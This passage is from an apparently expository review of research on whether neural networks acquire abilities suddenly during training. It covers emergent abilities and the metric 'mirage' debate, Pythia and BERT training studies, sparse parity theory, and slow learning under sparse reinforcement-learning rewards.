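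Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their measures could not predict when the jump would happen. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe nearly all the evidence for early warning as retrospective.

In at least one clear case, a measurable change inside the network came before the jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. All of them learned to copy repeated sequences, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe tracked how strongly any first-layer attention head attended to the previous item. That score passed a fixed threshold 825 to 1,125 steps before the copying ability appeared, and networks that crossed the threshold earlier also gained the ability earlier. A rule based on the training loss predicted this order equally well, but typically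 gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new networks. It predicted that the ability would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was correct for all 10 networks with a wider design and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. The rule raised no false alarms in six runs where Howe had made the ability impossible to learn.

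Next, Howe tried to break the rule with a language in which attending to the previous item is useful for its own sake. The alarm now went off in all 10 runs that could never learn to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, so a fixed number of steps no longer predicted when the ability would appear. Howe used a proportion instead, because the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability. In another test, the new rule was right for all five networks at a learning rate that had not been used to fit it.

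Singh and colleagues' result is consistent with this. Supplying the attention pattern does not remove the jump, but the pattern can still be a good predictor because its appearance indicates how far the rest of the network has probably developed.

Grokking was harder to forecast. On handwritten digits, a combination of measures gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. But on arithmetic, Howe found no rule that kept false alarms to 5%. Some networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump, yet never generalized.

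Larger models also provide some evidence. In the Pythia models, attention to the previous item had risen to about ten times its starting level at a checkpoint where the copying ability had barely begun, and the ability appeared by the next checkpoint. OLMo-2 also had a checkpoint with the attention pattern but not the ability. These comparisons confirm the order of events, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test a forecast for a single run.

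Howe's method requires a known precursor, which most abilities that worry developers do not have. It also needs similar runs for calibration, including some in which the ability cannot form, but the developer of a very large model usually has only one run.

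## Are the sudden gains of language models real or produced by the measurement?

The best-known sudden gains in AI come from comparing finished language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and without the changes they had suggested.

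Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also noted that a score that gives no credit for partly correct answers could hide steady improvement. On six of the tasks, the loss was already falling at model sizes where the score had not moved. They didn't think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks.

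### The mirage argument

A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered that flaw as a general explanation for sudden gains. They argued that models may improve smoothly with size while the researcher's choice of score makes the improvement look sudden.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p²⁰:

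| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

If an answer has 20 tokens and all must be correct, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two wrong tokens on average and adds 11 percentage points to the score. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 removes less than one wrong token but adds 46 points. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but their formula still produced curves much like the published ones. Small tests also make gains look more sudden, because a model that gets 1% of questions right has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test.

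"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric produces the sudden gains, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. Performance on the same outputs improved smoothly when measured by the number of token edits needed to correct them. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models had above-chance accuracy.

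Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold. If a model gives the correct option out of two a probability of 0.49, it scores 0, and at 0.51 it scores 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified by hand on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice.

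The formula explains why small models seem stuck at zero better than it explains why scores then rise steeply. For the whole-answer score to go from 10% to 90%, the loss per token has to fall about 22-fold, however long the answer is. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models, but the rise is steep on a graph of score against size only if the loss falls quickly as models grow. Large gaps in size between the tested models can also make a rise look steeper than it is. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so any rise between the last two happened somewhere within a 26-fold increase in size.

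Others objected that some jumps remain. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and translation from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks where changing the score did not smooth the curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score because it can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose each question on a test has four options, and each option is correct equally often. One model always puts all its probability on the first option, and another always gives every option 25%. With squared errors summed over the options, the first model's average Brier score is 1.5 and the second's is 0.75, which looks like a large improvement even though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

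*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that researchers who studied emergence this way concluded that abilities appear once the loss on the training text falls to a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous scores. Loss is more useful than model size for questions about gradient descent, because a single network's loss also falls as it trains. But the original debate was about model size, so neither side settles whether one network improves suddenly during training.

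### Following Pythia models through training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia language models during training. They used models of five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ten seeds for each size. The runs lasted 143,000 steps, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps after the earliest stage.

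In the main task, a model read a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply the missing token. Baherwani and colleagues counted the ability as present once the model gave the right token a higher probability than any other. They also tracked the probability itself, which stayed very low until one checkpoint and jumped at the next.

The jump came at very different times in models that differed only in their random seed. Larger models jumped earlier on average. All ten runs with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but some smaller models still could not do it when training ended. Three other tasks gave similar results: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right one of two people named in a sentence.

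To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the ability into the checkpoint before it, leaving the rest of the earlier network unchanged. They tried one head at a time, then copied the patterns of the 16 heads that had raised the right token's probability most. With all 16 patterns, the earlier checkpoint could do the task, but no single head was enough. For the repeated string, one head had to attend to the previous token and another to the token that the model should copy.

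Selecting heads by their effect makes some improvement likely, but it does not guarantee that attention alone will be enough. In the grid-filling network that Gopalani and colleagues studied, inserting fully trained attention weights into a checkpoint from the plateau did not improve it. The Pythia checkpoints came at most 1,000 steps before the ability appeared, so the parts of the network that use the attention were probably ready by then. The experiment does not show how long they had been ready.

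The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how abrupt we can say a change was. An interval of 1,000 steps is 0.7% of the run, so a change within it looks sudden on a graph of the whole of training, but it could have built up over 1,000 separate updates. Sahasrabudhe's network learned most of its lookup table over about that many steps, and its climb could look like a single jump if it were measured only as often as Pythia's checkpoints allow.

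Each of these abilities was also measured on a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for the copying task, the same model learned them at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise less sharply. The model did use some of the same attention heads across prompts, since the important heads overlapped almost five times as much as randomly chosen heads would.

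They then built tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew. In one, a one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each depending on three of the inputs. The loss fell in a series of drops, one each time the network learned another output. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the right inputs. When they steered the attention to the right inputs, the plateaus disappeared, as they had for Gopalani and Hu.

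MLP-Mixer, another kind of network, moves information between positions with a fixed set of learned weights instead of attention. It learned this task about ten times faster than the transformer, but did worse on a second task. The length of the wait therefore depends partly on the architecture, not only on gradient descent. The Pythia results come from simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models learn harder abilities the same way.

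### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Some of the smaller Pythia models gained the copying ability and others didn't, even though they were trained with the same recipe. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, had studied this kind of split with many more runs. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that handled the longer numbers well and another that did badly.

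This makes a graph with one run per size hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 70% at the third. A researcher who trains one model of each size may well see two failures and then a success, and report that the ability emerges at the third size, while another might see it emerge at the second. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

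There was also a real minimum size. Highly successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, at three layers when depth was varied and at two attention heads per layer when width was varied. These sizes were well below those at which success became the usual outcome. So a jump in a single series of models can appear at a much larger size than the one at which the ability first becomes learnable.

To avoid the cost of training hundreds of large models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion weights, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs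 split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. Guessing also gives 25%, so the jump mainly reflects learning to answer in the required format and is little evidence of knowledge.

In a third experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a rule about grammatical structure and a rule about word order. Test sentences then showed which rule each network had learned. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed the structural rule every time, and some followed the word-order rule every time. With three layers, the runs clustered around following the structural rule 70% of the time, and few applied either rule consistently.

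Zhao and colleagues compared finished runs, so their groups don't directly show how fast any network learned. But sudden learning would produce such groups. If the networks' waits before improving were spread evenly over 200,000 steps and each improvement took 1,000 steps, stopping every run at the same step would find only about one in 200 in the middle of improving. The two groups of question-forming networks need a different explanation, because they had learned different rules.

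### Grammar in BERT

In most of these cases, the jump appears in a test of one skill. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found a sudden drop in the overall loss of a full language model, BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained BERT on books and Wikipedia from three seeds, and in every run the loss dropped steeply at about the same stage. The drop took at least 10,000 updates.

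First, some attention heads rapidly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Then, while the loss was still falling, the network improved sharply on a grammar test made of sentence pairs. One pair was "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The network was right if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

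To test whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues penalised attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, neither change clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, these networks chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for networks trained normally. Encouraging this attention from the start left the grammar score at 74% but made the overall loss much worse.

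The penalty also led to a different sharp fall in the loss, at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy that relies more on distant words. When they removed the penalty early enough, grammatical attention still appeared suddenly, and suppressing it briefly even improved the network for a while. But if they waited until the network had adopted the other strategy, grammatical attention no longer appeared suddenly. One sudden gain had prevented another, which gives some support to the view that gradient descent refines the solution it already has.

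A sharp drop on a graph over training steps could appear just because the weights moved farther per step. If they moved ten times as far per step during the drop, ordinary progress would look ten times as fast. Chen and colleagues therefore replotted their curves against the overall size of the weights, their straight-line distance from the start, and the total distance they had travelled. The sharp changes remained in all three plots.

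Chen and colleagues could only estimate the distance the weights travelled by adding up the straight lines between checkpoints, which leaves out any detours in between. In Sahasrabudhe's network, the weights strayed from a straight path mostly during the plateau. If BERT's weights do the same, using the true distance would lengthen the plateau more than the drop, making the drop look even sharper. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different architecture or better optimiser settings might remove the jump altogether.

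### Which jumps survive a continuous score?

Based on the mirage argument, a simple way to check all these claims is to replace a score that has a threshold with one that can change by any amount. The results differ from case to case.

| Claimed jump | Continuous score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic, over model size (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Number of tokens to correct | Smooth improvement |
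| LaMDA multiple choice, over model size (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Brier score | Smooth improvement, though critics dispute the score |
| Adding longer numbers, across seeds (Zhao and colleagues) | Highest loss on any token of the answer | Still two groups |
| Qwen2.5 on MMLU, across seeds (Zhao and colleagues) | Loss on the questions | Still two groups |
| Repeating a string, over training (Baherwani and colleagues) | Probability of the right token | Still a jump between checkpoints |
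| BERT's grammar, over training (Chen and colleagues) | Relative probability of the right sentence | Still a sharp rise |

The score for adding longer numbers closely resembles exact match, because one bad token is enough to spoil it, but it has no cut-off. If a cut-off alone had produced the two groups, they should have merged under this score. The overall training loss of language models did not split into two groups across 80 seeds, so the groups are specific to certain skills.

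A continuous score can still exaggerate a jump. When the probability of the right token rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, then to 0.01 and then to 0.1, each tenfold rise lowers the loss by the same amount, about 2.3. On a graph of the probability, only the last rise is easy to see. So although the Pythia result rules out a pass-or-fail threshold as the cause, the loss on those prompts could have been falling for some time before the jump. The BERT result is stronger evidence that sudden gains are real, because its jump appears in the loss itself.

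Some measures that look continuous also contain thresholds. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. Statistics such as the number of correctly spelled words changed sharply at a point where the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But a word is spelled correctly only if every letter is right, so smooth progress on single letters could produce the same sharp change, as in the example with 20 tokens.

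### Smooth totals made of many jumps

BERT's overall loss has a visible drop, but the loss of most language models falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a smooth fall can be consistent with sudden learning. In their model, a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and some skills are useful far more often than others.

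To test the idea, they gave a network 500 small tasks at once. Each input named one task and contained 100 random bits, and the network had to say whether the sum of the three bits assigned to that task was odd or even. The kth most common task appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4, so the most common made up about 35% of the examples and the hundredth about 0.05%.

The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, mostly earlier for the more common tasks, and the total loss fell along a smooth curve. After the first few tasks, each drop was too small to notice in the total. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time to learn a task is inversely proportional to how often it comes up. If so, the hundredth most common task takes about 630 times as long to learn as the most common one.

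The experiment does not prove that language models learn this way, since the total loss would also fall smoothly if every part were learned gradually. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. They suggest this is because predicting one token usually draws on several skills. That may be right, but with enough hidden skills the theory could fit almost any curve.

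Later work has kept the idea of separate skills but questioned how networks learn them. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the skills from the structure of the data but suggests, based on its model, that networks learn them gradually and in parallel, rather than fully one by one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original theory predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps, which is the relationship that matters most here.

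*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* looks for the jumps directly. Its method tracks the loss on individual examples and divides each change in that loss among different directions of movement in the weights. The share for one direction is roughly the distance the weights moved in that direction multiplied by the slope of the example's loss along it. Examples whose shares change at the same time probably depend on the same skill.

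The method found such a skill in a 9-million-weight transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, but did not isolate the digits that involved carrying a 1. In the best of those groups, 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in a group found using single directions. About 36% of the single-direction groups changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, many of the groups matched particular grammatical constructions.

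These hidden changes are harder to interpret than BERT's because they appear in the share of the loss assigned to one direction, while the full loss on the same examples often stays smooth. The network may therefore learn some things suddenly even though its answers on those examples improve gradually. The researchers also chose the directions by how strongly the loss curved along them, and discarded those along which the average loss rose.

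## Can gradient descent find a solution when almost no signal points to it?

In the missing-signal version of the argument, gradient descent fails because the slope at the current weights hardly points towards the better solution. Researchers often study this with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a string of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. Michaud and colleagues' 500 small tasks were sparse parity puzzles with k = 3.

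### A nearly flat slope

Suppose n is 50 and k is 4, so there are 230,300 possible sets of hidden bits. A network that multiplies only three of the four hidden bits is right exactly half the time, no better than chance, because the fourth bit flips the answer at random.

Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 30 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find the bits quickly without trying every set. But gradient descent averages over many examples, which cancels out almost all of this information.

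In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) calculated how much signal remains. Their simplest case is a neuron whose weights all start equal, so it responds when the +1s outnumber the −1s. That response depends very slightly on combinations of bits, including the hidden combination. The slope for the weight on a hidden bit is therefore roughly n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 0.003 in the example, and the slopes for the other bits are about 50 times smaller. A batch of 128 examples estimates each slope with an error of around 0.09, some 30 times the signal.

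So the initial gradient points to the distant solution, but very faintly. With a batch of around n^k examples, a single step would reveal the hidden bits.

### Progress during the plateau

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on fresh random examples with up to 30 bits (n), of which up to four (k) mattered. All of the configurations could solve the puzzle within 100,000 steps, although some runs failed. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, and faster than that for larger n. In almost every configuration, the error barely moved for a long time and then dropped rapidly. In two wide networks with an unusual activation function, the error instead fell steadily from the start.

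SGD probably doesn't find the answer just because its noise moves the weights around at random until they land on it. Random search has the same chance of success at every step, so some runs should succeed early, but over a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start. Runs that shared their starting weights but used different random batches also finished at similar times, which suggests that the starting weights mattered more than luck during training.

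They then analysed a simplified network that divides the bits into k groups, with one hidden bit in each. It takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. On average, training changes only the weights on the hidden bits, and these speed one another up like the chain of multiplied weights described earlier. With three groups of 100 bits and every weight starting at 1, the equations give:

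| Training time (steps × learning rate) | Weight on each hidden bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

The hidden bits' weights double in the first half of training, but the other 99 bits in each group together still outweigh them. Barak and colleagues proved that, with three or more groups, the share of training time spent below 51% accuracy approaches 100% as the groups grow. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose gradually during the plateau, in a way that distinguished these runs from training on random answers.

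### Targets that stay out of reach

Waiting works when k is small, but the wait quickly becomes impossibly long as k grows. Theorists describe the limit with statistical queries, which give an algorithm averages over the data, each with a small error, instead of individual examples. Zhao explains that if the error is τ, one query can test only about 1/τ² parities. If any subset of 100 bits could be the hidden one, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. With an error of 0.001, each query tests about a million of them, so the algorithm needs around 10²⁴ queries.

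Furman and colleagues use parity to prove that gradient descent on all the data cannot learn some targets in a practical number of steps, even though ordinary networks can represent them. This can be true even if the loss landscape is benign, so removing barriers from the landscape would not be enough to make these targets learnable. Their proof concerns the worst case, so most targets may still be easy to learn.

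Statistical queries are an imperfect model of SGD because SGD sees individual examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that SGD can learn parities with a highly artificial network built for the purpose, even though statistical query theory would rule this out. They therefore proved limits for standard SGD directly. In their hard cases, the loss landscape is so flat that batch noise moves the weights almost like a random walk. With 10,000 input dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the direction that matters, and SGD stays near that level for a very long time.

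A hard target can become easy if parts of it are useful by themselves. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on the same four bits:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

To learn the first target, the network has to find all four bits together. To learn the second target, it can find z₁ from the first term, which makes z₂ easier to find from the second term, and so on. Abbe and colleagues define a target's leap as the largest number of new bits the network must find at once when it learns the terms in the best order. The first target has a leap of 4 and the second has a leap of 1.

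They conjecture that with d inputs, SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. With 100 inputs, this means about a million steps for the first target and 100 for the second, ignoring constant factors. A product of 20 bits would take about 10³⁸ steps. They proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, a particular class of targets and a modified form of SGD. They also trained an ordinary network on a target whose terms used 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. It learned the terms in that order, and the loss plateaued between drops.

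If every part of the shape detector that the cow classifier needs is useless without the others, the leap is large and training may never find the detector. If recognising legs or horns already helps a little, training can build the detector in small steps. The general bound in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) also depends on the network's size. Below a certain effective width, different targets produce the same all-zero record of slopes, so training cannot distinguish between them.

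### Rewards that almost never come

Reinforcement learning (RL) can have a similar problem. It trains a model on its own attempts, and developers use it to improve language models at mathematics and programming. With pass-or-fail rewards, a program scores each answer 1 or 0, and the update makes successful attempts more likely. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,024 attempts contains a success only about 10% of the time. In the other batches, every attempt scores 0, so there is nothing to reinforce.

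A model with two choices shows how this affects learning over time. Let p be its chance of choosing the right action, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the number that training adjusts. The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to x is p(1 − p). Gradient ascent, which climbs the slope instead of descending it, changes x at that rate. Each change in x then changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), so

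dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

where t is again the number of steps times the learning rate. While p is small, the right side is close to p², and the solution is roughly 1/p = 1/p₀ − t, where p₀ is the starting chance. The wait is therefore about 1/p₀. If p₀ is 0.0001, the chance has only doubled to 0.0002 halfway through the wait. Once it reaches 10%, it takes just 27 more units of time to reach 90%.

The same model learns much faster if training shows it the right answer and lowers the usual loss, −log p. The rate is then p(1 − p)², which is approximately p when p is small.

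| Starting chance of success | Time to 50% with pass-or-fail rewards | Time to 50% when shown the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Learning in the first column is slow because the model rarely produces the right action and learns about that action only when it does. Both columns describe gradient-based learning in very small steps, so the small steps don't explain the slowness.

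*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, in an example with K possible actions, gradient ascent stays in a poor region for a number of steps proportional to K. If the model starts by choosing evenly among the actions, p₀ is 1/K, so this agrees with a wait of 1/p₀.

With more than two actions, the right one can become less likely at first. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) study a model that is nearly certain of a poor action. When it tries something even worse, the update makes the poor action more likely still. They changed the update to give more weight to rare actions that do better than expected. In simple choice problems, their bound on the time to escape the poor action then grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds, so a different gradient rule can make the escape much faster.

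In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved a model in which an agent has to stop close to a target. Learning is fast near the target, but far from it, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance. Starting five target-widths away instead of three makes learning several hundred times slower. Carefully chosen exploration can reduce the exponential growth to polynomial growth, and large unplanned variation between episodes can have a similar effect.

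### The "RL grokking" experiments

The two-choice model suggests that a language model trained with rare rewards should improve little for a long time and then improve quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern. The paper takes the term "grokking" from supervised training, although here the reward on the training problems itself stays low before the rapid improvement.

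Sun and colleagues took their main task from Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for it, so that no model could have seen solutions in that form. In one family of problems, the program had to accept every tape containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a language model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

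The model made no progress with pass-or-fail rewards alone. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the model still solved under 1% of problems for about 450 steps. Its success rate then jumped and ended close to 100%.

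The warm-up probably worked because it made complete successes common enough to learn from. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts. About 7% of such batches contain at least one success when the success rate is 0.01%, compared with about 98% when it is 0.5%. The jump still came hundreds of updates after the warm-up ended.

A warm-up on other problems also worked, but only if they were related to the main task. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice with repeating patterns led to near-complete success on the main task, but practice with treating the colours as binary numbers did not. Replaying earlier successful programs made the jump happen earlier but slowed the improvement after it. On a harder family, the model never produced a fully correct program,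 even with the warm-up.

They found another jump when they trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could already solve a few of the basic problems, so pass-or-fail rewards were enough to train it. After a long period near zero, its success rate on the training problems rose to about 70% at around step 200.

### Easy problems as a route to hard ones

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, which can shorten the wait. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved when this happens for a small transformer that must carry out a chain of L operations. The model can already do each operation but has to learn which one comes next, and it receives a reward only if the final result is right.

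Let Δ measure how strongly the model prefers the right operation at each step, from 0 for no preference to 1 for certainty. Apart from lucky guesses, the model completes a chain of L steps with probability about Δ^L, and the slope is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ). If Δ is 0.9, the model completes a chain of 5 steps 59% of the time and a chain of 45 steps less than 1% of the time. This multiplication also weakens the training signal, so it delays the learning itself, unlike in the mirage argument.

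When training mixes chains of several lengths, the model learns from the short ones to choose the right operation, which eventually lets it solve longer ones. Huang and colleagues proved that how learning progresses depends on the ratio between one length and the next. If the ratio is very large, the model masters one length, makes no visible progress on the next for a long time, and then masters it quickly. With a moderate ratio, it starts to succeed at the next length while still learning from the previous one, and the plateaus are much shorter.

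They also trained language models to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When it trained on every length from three to nine digits, it progressed steadily from easier to harder problems. With only three, six and nine digits, it hit a long plateau and never learned the nine-digit problems. These runs support the predicted plateaus better than the predicted jumps, because accuracy on the hardest problems stayed at zero until training ended.

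Vastola and Rajan found that adding more actions before the reward hardly slowed learning, which seems to contradict this. But in their model only the sum of the movements matters, so one movement can make up for another. In Huang and colleagues' chains, a wrong operation almost always ruins the result. The theorem also covers only difficulty that comes from the length of the chain. A hard problem may instead require a skill that can't be learned from the easy ones.

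Earlier training can supply such skills. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took copies of OLMo-2 from different points in its pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. They gave each copy the same 500 steps of RL on arithmetic word problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average. After 3,896 billion tokens, it raised accuracy by 79.5 points, from 2.5%.

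The starting score predicted the gain poorly. Two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The two-choice model cannot explain this, because in that model p₀ alone determines the wait. In a real network, one update changes the chance of many answers at once. An update that makes one correct solution more likely may help with every similar problem or with none, depending on whether the network already represents what the problems have in common.

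Random rewards barely helped during pretraining, with an average gain of 0.5 points for the early copy and 4.3 for the late one. But shortly after OLMo-2 moved on to more specialised data, they raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Half of the eight runs accounted for most of this gain, and at some later points random rewards made the model worse. Since these rewards carry no information about which answers are right, the successful runs must have drawn largely on abilities the model already had.

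### New procedures or stronger old ones?

A jump during RL could therefore mean that the model has discovered a new procedure, or that it now reliably uses one it previously used very rarely. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

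The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

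Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems. The original models also did well on programming tasks, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

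However, pass@k is a lenient measure of what a model can already do. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Raising that 1% to nearly 100% may not give the model a new procedure, but someone who asks once will almost always get a correct answer instead of almost never.

Another argument is that RL on a model's own attempts cannot reinforce an answer the model never produces. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this argument with ProRL, a study which found that prolonged RL let models solve some problems they had failed despite extensive sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a direct reply to Yue and colleagues, argues that a suitable order of training problems can also extend the range of problems a model can solve.

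Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria result is the clearest case for discovery, since the model went from no successes to nearly complete success in a language it had never seen. But its original chance of success may not have been zero, because about 12,800 failures (128 attempts at each of 100 test problems) are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%. The warm-up also rewarded partly correct programs, which gave the model more guidance than a pass-or-fail reward would. Yue and colleagues tested whether RL with simple rewards extends a model's range, and Sun and colleagues agree that such rewards alone failed on this task.

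In the bouncing-ball experiments, a model trained on separate skills solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them in ways it had not practised, compared with almost none before training. It stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat perfectly. These results suggest that the model learned to combine procedures, but they give little evidence that it could invent one unlike those it had practised.

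More recent work still mostly favours the view that RL strengthens abilities a model already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that models can check their work and abandon a failing approach before RL. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites counts in which only 0–1% of problems on two mathematics tests were solvable by the RL-trained model but not the base model, with up to 1,024 attempts. But it points out that this evidence is observational. A direct test would identify knowledge that a model lacks, supply it, and check whether the model can then learn through RL to solve problems that depend on it.

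## Does a network trained by gradient descent behave like a person who has an insight?

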